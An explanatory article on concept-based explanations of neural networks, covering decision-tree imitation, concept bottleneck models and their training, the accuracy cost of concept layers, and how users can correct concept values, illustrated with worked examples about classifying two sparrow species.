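# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: human editing and regularisation by rules

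## Neural networks, concepts, decision trees and regularisers

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Its methods explain a neural network's decisions using concepts such as "striped chest" or "bone spur" instead of pixels and weights. Some also let a person change what the network does by editing the explanation.

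The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, a copy of the image in which bright regions mark the pixels that most affected the output. It shows where the evidence was but gives no reason that a person could check or correct. Suppose a network mislabels a photograph of a sparrow and the map is bright over the chest. The network may have responded to stripes, the colour of the feathers or the shadow of a twig, and the map can look the same in each case. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) printed two nearly identical maps for a single photograph, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a transverse flute. Rudin grants that such maps help to show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out. But the viewer has to supply the reason, which is why Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues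 (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, class a heat map as an implicit explanation and put logical rules at the explicit end of their scale. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still start from the same gap between highlighted pixels and meaningful concepts.

A concept is a property that a person can name and check in an input. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), uses the word more broadly to also include clusters of similar images that a network forms by itself, typical training images or parts of them, and phrases from written descriptions of a class. The narrower sense suits editing better, because a person has to work out what a cluster stands for before correcting it.

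In an invented example, a birdwatcher wants a program that can tell apart photographs of two sparrow species, A and B. Three concepts are available: striped chest, warm-coloured eyebrow and crested head. Species A usually has both the striped chest and the warm-coloured eyebrow, species B usually lacks at least one of them, and crests occur in both species.

### The classifier and its training

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For the sparrows, the input is a photograph, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers. The last layer produces one score per species. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, such as 0.8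 for A and 0.2 for B, and the classifier returns the more probable species. The weights and some added constants are the network's parameters, usually written together as θ. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 62 million parameters, too many for anyone to work out the reason for a classification by reading them.

Training means finding good values for θ. It needs photographs with known species and a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, derives from the probability that the model gives to the observed classes. For one photograph it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct species. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so a confident mistake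 produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The birdwatcher cares about accuracy, the share of photographs that the network labels correctly, but accuracy is a poor guide for training because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every label the same. The loss does change slightly, which is enough to guide training.

Gradient descent exploits this. For each parameter the training program computes the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction,

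θ ← θ − η × (slope of the loss at θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it repeats the procedure with further photographs, often many thousands of times.

Very different parameters can fit the same training photographs, so a low loss is not enough to determine which to prefer. *Weight Decay*, another chapter of the textbook, illustrates this with a model that takes readings from two thermometers hanging side by side and has one weight for each. The weights 1 and 1 give almost the same output as the weights 501 and −499, because the two readings are almost equal and both pairs of weights sum to 2. But if the first thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high, the first model's output shifts by 0.1 and the second's by 50.1. Plain training will still pick the second model if it happens to fit the noise in a small training set better.

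A regulariser guards against this. It is a term in the training loss that penalises an unwanted property of the model:

total loss = data loss + λ × penalty.

The data loss is the cross-entropy from before, or some other measure of error. The engineer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the data loss. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at a very large λ the data hardly matter. For the thermometers, a suitable penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, which comes to 1 for the first model and 250,001 for the second. Even with λ at 0.001, the penalty adds 250 more to the second model's total than to the first's, far more than fitting noise could reduce the data loss. Gradient descent follows the slope of the total. With this penalty, each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), a number just below 1, and then makes the usual move.

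The penalty in the formula can apply to things other than large weights. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) proposes tree regularisation, which makes networks more readable by penalising those that only a large decision tree can imitate.

### Decision trees and fidelity

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test, until a path ends in a leaf that holds a label. Each test concerns a single property. With numerical data it compares one quantity with a threshold, such as a blood pressure above 140; with concepts it checks whether the concept is present. A tree for the sparrows needs two tests:

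- Is the chest striped? If not, the label is B.
- If it is, is the eyebrow warm-coloured? If so, the label is A; if not, B.

The concept "crested head" is not in the tree, so it cannot affect the label. A path applies only if all its conditions hold, and paths that end in the same label are alternatives. The tree therefore amounts to the rule that a bird is an A if its chest is striped and its eyebrow is warm-coloured, and otherwise a B. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, see the main promise of concepts as letting people build complex rules out of them.

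A birdwatcher can work through the tree's two tests by hand and arrive at the label, but can't do this with a heat map. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) stress this difference in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. A list of important features shows a person what mattered, but to reproduce a decision the person also needs the procedure that leads from the features to the output. The tree must also be small, because one with hundreds of tests is as hard to follow as many networks, even though each test is simple.

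Programs usually grow a decision tree from labelled examples. They try many possible tests, keep the one that best separates the classes, and repeat the process within each branch. To explain a network, one labels the examples with the network's outputs instead of their true classes, so that the tree imitates the network. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples in the lower branches, because few examples reach them. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, makes up for this by using the network to label new inputs. It generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests higher up on the path and has the network label them. In their experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing a test.

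A tree's fidelity to the network is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, whereas its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Suppose the sparrow network labels 80 of 100 test photographs correctly and a tree agrees with it on 90. The tree's fidelity is 0.90, but its accuracy can be anywhere between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on whether the network was right or wrong on the ten photographs where they disagree. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) points out that an imitation can have high fidelity and still miss the part of the pattern in the data that lets the network predict better than simpler models. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for learning about the network, while a birdwatcher who wants to learn about sparrows needs accuracy.

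Even then, a fidelity score covers only a finite set of test inputs. Some methods in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) require the imitation to equal the original on every possible input. Rudin doubts that anything less is enough for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and one that always agreed could replace the model. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a tree that disagrees with the network only on blurred photographs is still a good guide to how the network handles sharp ones. But the fidelity score alone does not show where the disagreements fall.

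Rudin's other, more fundamental objection is that a tree can give the same labels as a network but compute them differently. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data sets she has worked with, so an imitation of the model could use race, match most of its predictions, and wrongly suggest that the model uses race too.

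### Concepts beside the network and concepts inside it

The same gap appears when researchers look for concepts in a trained network. They can collect photographs with and without striped chests, run them through the network, record the activity of one inner layer, and fit a small classifier that separates the two groups. If it succeeds, the layer carries information about stripes, but this does not show that the network uses that information to choose its label. Lee and colleagues warn that such a detector may have picked up a mere correlation. The detector is also separate from the network, so changing its output from "striped" to "not striped" does not change the predicted species. *Show and Tell* (2025) distinguishes the two families of methods on this basis, because explanations after the fact do not let a user intervene in a prediction.

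The alternative is to build the network so that its decision passes through the concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied for x-rays and birds, the prediction has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The function g converts the photograph x into concept values, and f computes a label ŷ from those values alone. Suppose g returns 1 for striped chest, 1 for warm-coloured eyebrow and 0 for crested head, and f returns species A. If someone changes the first value to 0 and runs f again, the label may change to B. If each value must be 0 or 1, three concepts allow only eight combinations, so comparing f with the two-test tree on all eight shows whether they always agree.

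Editing a concept can change the label only if the network computes the label from the concepts, and not every network that predicts concepts does this. Koh and colleagues mention networks that predict the concepts and the label side by side from the same image, so overwriting a concept has no effect on the label. In other designs the label depends on both the concepts and the image. An edit then has some effect, but information about the same property can still reach the label directly from the image.

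The bottleneck guarantees only that the label is computed from a number named "striped chest". Whether that number tracks stripes depends on how well g recognises them and on what other information g encodes in it.

### Three things a person may change

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Editable XAI* that most explanations are read-only, so a user who disagrees with one cannot act on the disagreement. But "editing an explanation" can mean quite different acts, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

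The birdwatcher may correct a concept value for one input, which researchers call an intervention. In one photograph, a twig's shadow falls across a plain chest, and g returns "striped". She sets "striped" to 0, and f recomputes the label. The parameters don't change, so the next photograph with a similar shadow will produce the same mistake.

She may also make a global edit, which changes the model for all inputs. If she finds that the crested head concept only adds noise, she can delete it or set the weight that links it to species A to zero. The edit affects every later photograph, including many she has never seen, so a bad edit does equally widespread damage.

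She may instead change the rule that the model should follow, for instance by stating that a bird without a striped chest is never species A. This doesn't change the network until someone builds the rule into its parameters, for instance by adding a penalty for every training photograph on which the network breaks it. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the data loss, and the trained network may still break the rule occasionally. Chen and colleagues instead convert a tree that the user has written directly into a network, which further training can then adjust. The last two acts coincide only where f is itself a tree, because the rule is then the model.

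These definitions leave open whether people can recognise and correct a wrong concept or a bad rule in a reasonable time without an engineer's help, and whether correct edits improve predictions or can make them worse. It is also unclear in advance what trees and rules add to training that the data do not already supply, and how much they reduce accuracy. Other methods explain networks through concepts without asking anyone to edit anything, so an editable model has to offer enough benefit over them to justify the effort of building it.

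## Building and training a concept layer

A concept bottleneck model has two functions, a concept encoder g and a label predictor f, which both learn from labelled examples. Koh and colleagues built g from existing image classifiers by resizing one layer to have one output per concept and adding a loss that trains each output to predict its concept. The label predictor is much smaller. For birds, it was a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. For knee x-rays, it was a network of three small layers.

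A linear f is easy to read. Take a new pair of sparrow species, again A and B, for which a striped chest is evidence for A and a warm-coloured eyebrow is evidence against it:

score for A = −1 + 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm eyebrow.

If g returns 0.2 for the striped chest and 0.1 for the warm eyebrow, A's score is −1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.6. With B's score fixed at 0, the softmax turns this into a probability of about 0.35 for A, so the model returns B. If the eyebrow value stayed at 0.1, any striped-chest value above 0.4 would make A's score positive and change the label to A.

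### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training needs photographs x for which someone has recorded both the species y and the true concept values c. Write L_Y for the loss on the label and L_C for the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y).
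- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c).

In independent training, f learns from true concept values, which for the sparrows are always 0 or 1. In use, f receives values such as 0.2 from g, and some of them are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the weakness of independent training, and the close tie to the human meaning of the concepts as its strength. Sequential training removes the mismatch. If g tends to return only 0.6 for striped birds seen from behind, f can learn to treat 0.6 as a yes. In joint training, the slope of the label loss also reaches g, so g's parameters shift towards whatever helps to separate the species.

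The weight λ on the concept loss limits that shift. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network, and as λ becomes very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Suppose the sparrow in the example really is a B with a plain chest and no warm eyebrow. The label loss is −ln 0.65, or 0.44, and the concept loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9, or 0.33. At λ = 1 the total loss is 0.77, and both losses contribute substantially. At λ = 0.01 the concept loss contributes less than one per cent of the total.

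Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate labels while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data. The concept loss for birds sums over 112 concepts, so it carries more weight than λ = 0.01 suggests. The knee data has only ten concepts, and a joint model trained on it with λ = 0.01 predicted them less accurately.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between predicting concepts and identifying species. They used a network whose features each depend on only a small patch of the photograph. When they trained it on concepts alone, it predicted 90 per cent of the concept values correctly, and a linear classifier could identify the species of 43 per cent of the birds from those values. Adding the label loss raised species accuracy to 55 per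 cent but lowered concept accuracy to 71 per cent.

### Hard concepts, soft concepts and vectors

The engineer also has to decide whether g passes on hard or soft concepts. A soft concept is the predicted probability itself, while a hard concept is that probability converted to 0 or 1, usually with the cut at 0.5. In the sparrow example, both give the label B. The hard values are 0 and 0, which give a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27 for A. If g had returned 0.45 for the striped chest, the soft score would be 0.15 and the label would be A, but the hard score would still be −1 and the label would still be B.

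Hard concepts are the clearer of the two, because a birdwatcher can check a 1 against the photograph. They also discard a lot of information. Six hard concepts allow only 64 combinations, but one task in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) has six concepts for 256 classes of celebrity photographs. Even a model that recognised all six perfectly could not tell most of those classes apart.

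Soft concepts keep g's uncertainty, which f can use, but a value such as 0.45 is harder for a birdwatcher to interpret. The stripes may be faint or half hidden, or g may have learned to encode something else in that number, a problem called leakage. For the birds, Koh and colleagues mostly passed f raw scores that had not yet been converted to the range from 0 to 1, and these are even harder to read. Their joint model labelled 80.1 per cent of the photographs correctly with raw scores and 77.6 per cent with probabilities.

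Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, replace the single number with a vector, a short list of numbers. For each concept the network computes from the photograph one vector for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻. From the two it computes a probability p that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

With p = 0.2, c⁺ = (4, 1) and c⁻ = (0, 2), the label predictor receives (0.8, 1.8). Vectors used in practice are longer. In one of the bird experiments, each had 16 numbers, so 28 concepts became 448 inputs to f. Training is joint, with a weight on the concept loss as before.

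On an artificial task whose concepts leave out much of what determines the label, embeddings improved accuracy by up to 45 percentage points over hard and soft concepts. On the celebrity photographs, they also beat an ordinary network without concepts by 5 points.

The drawback is that p no longer determines what f receives. Two photographs with the same 0.2 for "striped chest" can have different vectors, and the entries of those vectors have no names. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors are still interpretable, because when two images have similar vectors, the concept tends to be present in both or absent from both. This shows that the vector contains information about the concept, but it may contain other information too. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the species from the displayed probabilities alone. It got 70 per cent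 right, against 77 per cent for the model itself and 75 per cent for a classifier that received the vectors. When they trained on concept labels made separately for each photograph, the gap between the probability-only classifier and the model grew from 7 percentage points to 15. The displayed probabilities therefore show only part of the information the model uses to predict the species.

### Where the concepts come from

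All of this assumes that someone has recorded the true concept values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that very few real-world datasets include them. The amount of labelling needed for CUB, the standard dataset, shows why. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and one paid online worker per photograph judged 312 attributes, which comes to nearly 3.7 million judgements.

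These judgements are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if workers marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow was labelled as having black wings. They kept 112 attributes. The vote removes careless errors, but it also assigns a leg colour to birds whose legs are out of the frame. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the worker's own judgement in only about 82 per cent of cases. And because every bird of a species now has the same concept values, a network can score perfectly on concepts by recognising the species and, in effect, looking up its values. The knee x-rays are a better case because radiologists assessed ten features in each image, and they use those features to grade arthritis anyway.

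A language model can supply the list of concepts instead. Typically the engineer gives it the class names and asks for features of each class. An image-text model such as CLIP then scores how well each photograph matches each feature. It does this by converting pictures and phrases into vectors that lie close together when the two match. These scores replace all the human concept labels, though someone still has to label the species.

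The lists have their own faults, since the language model writes them without seeing the photographs. In a side-by-side comparison in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), one method's concepts included where a bird breeds and another's included its diet, neither of which a photograph shows. A third produced many near-duplicates of the same few features. The paper's own method needs no list. A model writes five captions for each photograph, a program deletes the species names, and a text classifier predicts the species from the remaining text. The concepts are the phrases whose removal most lowers the correct species' score.

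Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, put the naming last. Their method, AnyBottle, published in October 2026, starts from a pool of unnamed features, which they obtain with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites another network's inner activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. The pool for images has 8,192 features. An ordinary classifier built on the same image network, the teacher, guides the selection, which runs in rounds:

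1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the features selected so far. Call what is left over the residual, R.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that affect the teacher's output but not the current label predictor's.
3. Among the features active in those regions, add the one that best matches the residual. Its score is ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists the activity of feature j on every image.
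4. Retrain the small label predictor and repeat, until it is about as accurate as the teacher or further rounds stop helping.

On a set of ten easily separated classes, for instance, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition. That set needed 34 features, while a set of 102 kinds of flower needed 166 and one of seven kinds of skin lesion needed 447. Across six image datasets, the results ranged from 1.1 points above the teacher to 2.2 points below it. Without guidance, when Stammer and colleagues picked features at random, they needed an average of 231 instead of 145, and the average shortfall from the teacher grew from 0.4 points to 2.1. Hard versions of the features also work, but more are usually needed, such as 90 instead of 34 on the easy set.

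AnyBottle removes the need to label concepts or write a list of them, but someone still has to check the features' names. A program tests what each feature responds to and proposes a name. A person can check a few dozen proposals, or even a few hundred, but hardly 8,192. The names can be misleading. One feature named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" was also active on what look like chainsaw handles. The method also reproduces the teacher's mistakes, because it selects whatever features reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the teacher recognises a bird by the branch it sits on, the branch will probably be among the selected features.

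Selection can also shorten a list of concepts that people have already labelled. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, ranked 112 bird concepts by how informative each is about the species, minus its overlap with those ranked above it. Accuracy was 71.8 per cent with the top 32 concepts and 73.2 per cent with all 112. The ranking requires labels for every concept, so it saves little labelling, but it leaves a user with far fewer values to check later.

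### The accuracy cost

The standing objection to concept layers is that they make the network worse at its task. Koh and colleagues' results from 2020 were mixed. On the birds, their ordinary network labelled 82.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, against 80.1 per cent for joint training, 76.0 for independent and 75.7 for sequential. The concept layer helped slightly on the knees, where the task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.441 for the ordinary network, 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for joint and sequential training. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

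Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which all relationships are linear. Let d be the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. The excess error is the error beyond what even the best possible model would make. With enough training data, the independent model's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

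((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.1. A few cleanly measured concepts can therefore cut the excess error to a tenth. But the derivation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, which is false when the concept set is incomplete.

Recent comparisons show how much this matters. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of concept model and an ordinary network on three datasets, all using ResNet50 as the image network. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the bird dataset and a set of animal photographs. The table gives label accuracy in per cent, with a range where a paper tested several variants.

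| Dataset | Source | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Concept embeddings | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Alshami and colleagues | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 | 73 |
| PartImageNet | Alshami and colleagues | 9–10 | 71–72 | 75 | 77 |
| Pascal-Part | Alshami and colleagues | 52–70 | 80–83 | 81 | 89 |
| Birds (CUB) | Galliamov and colleagues | 64–76 | 64–71 | 76 | 92 |
| Animals (AwA2) | Galliamov and colleagues | 84–88 | 85–88 | 88 | 89 |

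PartImageNet is the extreme case, with only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes. The hard models recognise 98 per cent of the concepts correctly but still classify images poorly. Even when Alshami and colleagues gave a classifier the true concept values, its accuracy was only about 12 per cent. The problem is therefore the concept set, and a better encoder would not fix it. The soft and embedding models do far better with the same 40 concepts, but only because they pass on more information than whether each part is present.

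The two papers disagree on the birds, mostly about the ordinary network's accuracy. Their concept models perform similarly, but the ordinary network reaches 73 per cent in Alshami and colleagues' paper and 92 in Galliamov and colleagues'. The first paper's figures suggest that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy, while the second's suggest a loss of at least 16 points. Bird accuracies vary a great deal between papers. Label-free CBM, a well-known method that uses concept lists from a language model, scores 58.6 per cent in Cagliyan and colleagues' table and 74.1 in Chen, Lin and colleagues'. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of image network. In Cagliyan and colleagues' table, concept models built on older convolutional networks score between 59 and 70 per cent on the birds, and two built on newer vision transformers score 84 and 87.

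A concept model that matches the ordinary network's accuracy may be using more than the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' concept judgements for each bird photograph, without the image, and the best identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time. Models that score above 70 per cent must be using information beyond these judgements. Some of it may be legitimate, since the judgements contain errors and a yes or no cannot record how curved a beak is. The rest is information about the species that has entered the concept values by other routes.

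The objection therefore holds for hard concepts when the concept set is incomplete, and the loss can then be very large. For soft concepts and embeddings the loss is often a few points, but they keep some of that accuracy by making the concepts less clear. Better training can narrow the gap. Galliamov and colleagues added a regulariser that penalises information about the image retained in the concept values. On the aPY dataset, it raised a soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent, close to the ordinary network's 86.6, but on the birds the same model gained only about 2 points. An engineer who already has concept labels can train f on the true values before building g. If that classifier does badly, the concept set needs work first.

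## Correcting a concept in a single case

In an intervention, the user compares g's concept values with the photograph and overwrites any that look wrong. The program then runs f again. In the sparrow example, values of 0.2 for the striped chest and 0.1 for the warm eyebrow gave species A a score of −0.6 and a probability of about 0.35. Suppose the birdwatcher sees faint stripes and sets the striped-chest value to 1. The score becomes −1 + 3 − 0.2 = 1.8, the probability of A rises to 0.86, and the label changes from B to A.

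The same operation can be used to ask what-if questions. A radiologist who agrees that the joint space in a knee x-ray is too narrow can still set that value to "normal" and see whether the model then predicts milder arthritis. Koh and colleagues stress that the result describes the model's behaviour, not what would happen to the patient. In their example, swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Reducing the swelling would therefore not cure the arthritis, but correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the prediction.

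### Corrections copied from the dataset

Koh and colleagues simulated expert corrections with a program that replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones, so no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. For the knee x-rays, they tried replacing each of the ten concepts alone on held-out images, ranked the concepts by how much this improved the predicted grade, and used that order for every patient. Replacing two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger change than any difference between the training schemes.

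The independently trained model performed slightly worse than the others before any correction but best once the program had replaced all ten values. Its label predictor had learned from recorded concept values, which are what a correction supplies. A label predictor with a single linear layer gained less from corrections than one with three layers, although both were about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Substituting correct values slightly worsened the performance of a joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss.

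The program corrected bird concepts in randomly chosen groups. For example, it supplied everything about wing colour at once, as a person would after a single question. It took several groups to produce a large gain. The label predictors of the joint and sequential models receive raw scores, and "present" has no obvious raw score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead responded better to corrections, though it was less accurate without them.

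Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they rest on the assumptions that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. The second assumption, a result of the majority vote, matters a great deal, because a program that fills in enough of the shared values has almost identified the species. Skirzyński and colleagues ran a similar test on 25 of the species, using the workers' separate judgements for each photograph. Their model identified 39.6 per cent of the birds without corrections and 42.5 per cent after up to ten. Correcting all 312 attributes, which is impractical for a person to do for each bird, raised this to 70.6 per cent.

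Medical images are a fairer test, since clinicians assess each one separately. On photographs of skin lesions with seven concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues' model improved from 69.0 per cent to 72.5 per cent after at most one correction, and to 83.8 per cent after up to five. In the knee data, a single radiologist provided most of the concept values, while at least two read each x-ray to grade it. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say careful studies with people would be needed to show it.

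Some simulations depend more directly on knowing the correct answer. Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes that their caption-based model misclassified most often and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points on three datasets. They describe this as human intervention, but choosing the phrase requires knowing the correct class. The result shows that the classifier responds to the phrases, but it is little evidence of how much a person who doesn't know the species could help.

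### Which concept to ask about first

Checking concepts takes an expert's time, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept. The simplest picks the one that g is least sure about, meaning the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. Another picks the concept whose correction would change the label probabilities most, on average. Let p be the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ the current label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ the label probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1. The concept's priority is

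(1 − p) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + p × D(ŷ₁, ŷ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

For the striped chest, p is 0.2. Setting it to 0 would barely change the prediction (D = 0.04), but setting it to 1 would change the prediction a lot (D = 0.54), so the chest's priority is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.14. The same calculation for the warm eyebrow gives 0.02, so the birdwatcher should look at the chest first. The uncertainty rule gives the same order, because the chest's 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than the eyebrow's 0.1. The two rules would differ if g returned 0.5 for a crested head, which has no weight in f. The uncertainty rule would put the crest first, although checking it could not affect the label, while the second rule would give it a priority of 0.

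On the birds, halving the error took 43 corrections of single attributes in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. When one question covered a whole group of attributes, such as wing colour, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the rule. The group figures are closer to what a user would experience, and the saving is still about a third. On a set of skin photographs, the expected-change rule did best, with a smaller advantage over random order. That rule also needs more computing, because f has to run 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds. For a small f, this takes almost no time compared with an expert's work.

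Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first. This worked exceptionally well, but it requires the true values, so it only shows how much the practical rules could be improved. Neither practical rule accounts for whether the person can answer. If the bird has its back to the camera, for example, the person can't answer a question about its chest, even if the rule gives that question high priority.

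### Getting more out of each correction

In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting one value leaves all the others as they were, even when the correction makes them implausible. Stochastic concept bottleneck models instead predict how the errors in different concepts go together. For each input they give every concept a mean raw score and every pair of concepts a covariance. When the user changes concept 1, the mean of concept 2 changes too:

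new mean of 2 = old mean of 2 + (covariance of 1 and 2 / variance of 1) × change in 1.

Suppose the concept "striped chest" has a raw score of −1.4 (a probability of 0.2) and "streaked back" has a raw score of −0.85 (a probability of 0.3). The first score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the second. If the birdwatcher confirms the stripes and the program raises the first score by 4, the second rises by 2, and the probability of a streaked back becomes 0.76, so one answer updates both concepts. If the bird has a striped chest but a plain back, the extra update introduces a new mistake.

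Training can also prepare a network for corrections. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained concept embedding models, the program overrode each concept at random with a probability of 0.25, passing on the pure "present" or "absent" vector instead of a mixture. With the vectors from the earlier example, confirming the striped chest changes the input to f from (0.8, 1.8) to (4, 1). Because f often receives such inputs in training, the label loss pushes the two vectors apart wherever the difference helps to identify the class. Intervention-aware concept embedding models extend this idea by simulating whole sequences of corrections during training. The training penalises a wrong label more heavily after corrections than before, and also teaches a component to choose which concept to ask about next.

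The birdwatcher still has to correct the same mistake every time a twig casts a shadow across a plain chest. To avoid this, Steinmann and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that stores earlier mistakes with the corrections that fixed them. If a new photograph produces activity inside the network close to that of a stored case, the program can flag a likely mistake or reapply the old correction. A bad entry is easy to delete because the network's parameters stay the same. How well the method works depends on whether photographs that produce similar activity also lead to the same mistake.

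### Correcting a network that has no concept layer

Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to do any of this in an ordinary network. Even if a detector finds stripes in the activity of an inner layer, it isn't obvious how to change that activity so that only the stripes change. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a method. They split a trained network at an inner layer. The lower part turns the photograph into a list of activations z, and the upper part, here called u, turns z into a label. A correction then takes three steps:

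1. Fit a probe q, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from z, on images with concept labels.
2. Take the concept values c′ that the user wants and find new activations z′ that make λ × L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′) as small as possible.
3. Run u on z′ to get the new label.

The first term in step 2 is small when the probe's output matches the user's correction. The second is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the only two activations are 0.2 and 0.8, and the probe's raw score for a striped chest is 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 5. The score is −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23. Raising it by 5 would bring the probability to 0.98. Changing z₁ alone would require a shift of 1.67, but moving both activations in proportion to their weights, by 0.6 and 0.8, requires a shift of only length 1. The new activations are 0.8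 and 1.6. Because c′ contains a value for every concept, the first term also penalises a change that corrects the stripes but disturbs the probe's value for the eyebrow.

The probe may have picked up something that u does not use, in which case z′ satisfies the probe and the label stays the same. Laguna and colleagues therefore define a measure, intervenability, for how much corrections help. It is the average of

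L_Y(label before correction, y) − L_Y(label after correction, y)

over the inputs and over the corrections that a user might make. The formula works for concept bottleneck models too. If the sparrow really is an A, confirming its stripes lowers the loss from 1.04 to 0.15, a contribution of about 0.9. The distribution of corrections can represent a perfect user, a careless one, or one who follows a rule such as Shin and colleagues'.

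A network can also increase this measure by doing worse before the correction. To avoid this problem when fine-tuning a network to respond better to corrections, Laguna and colleagues minimise only the loss after the correction. They adjust only u, so the activations and the probe remain valid. The fine-tuning needs concept labels for a fairly small set of images. In Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), the first version of the same paper, this set was a fifth of each dataset.

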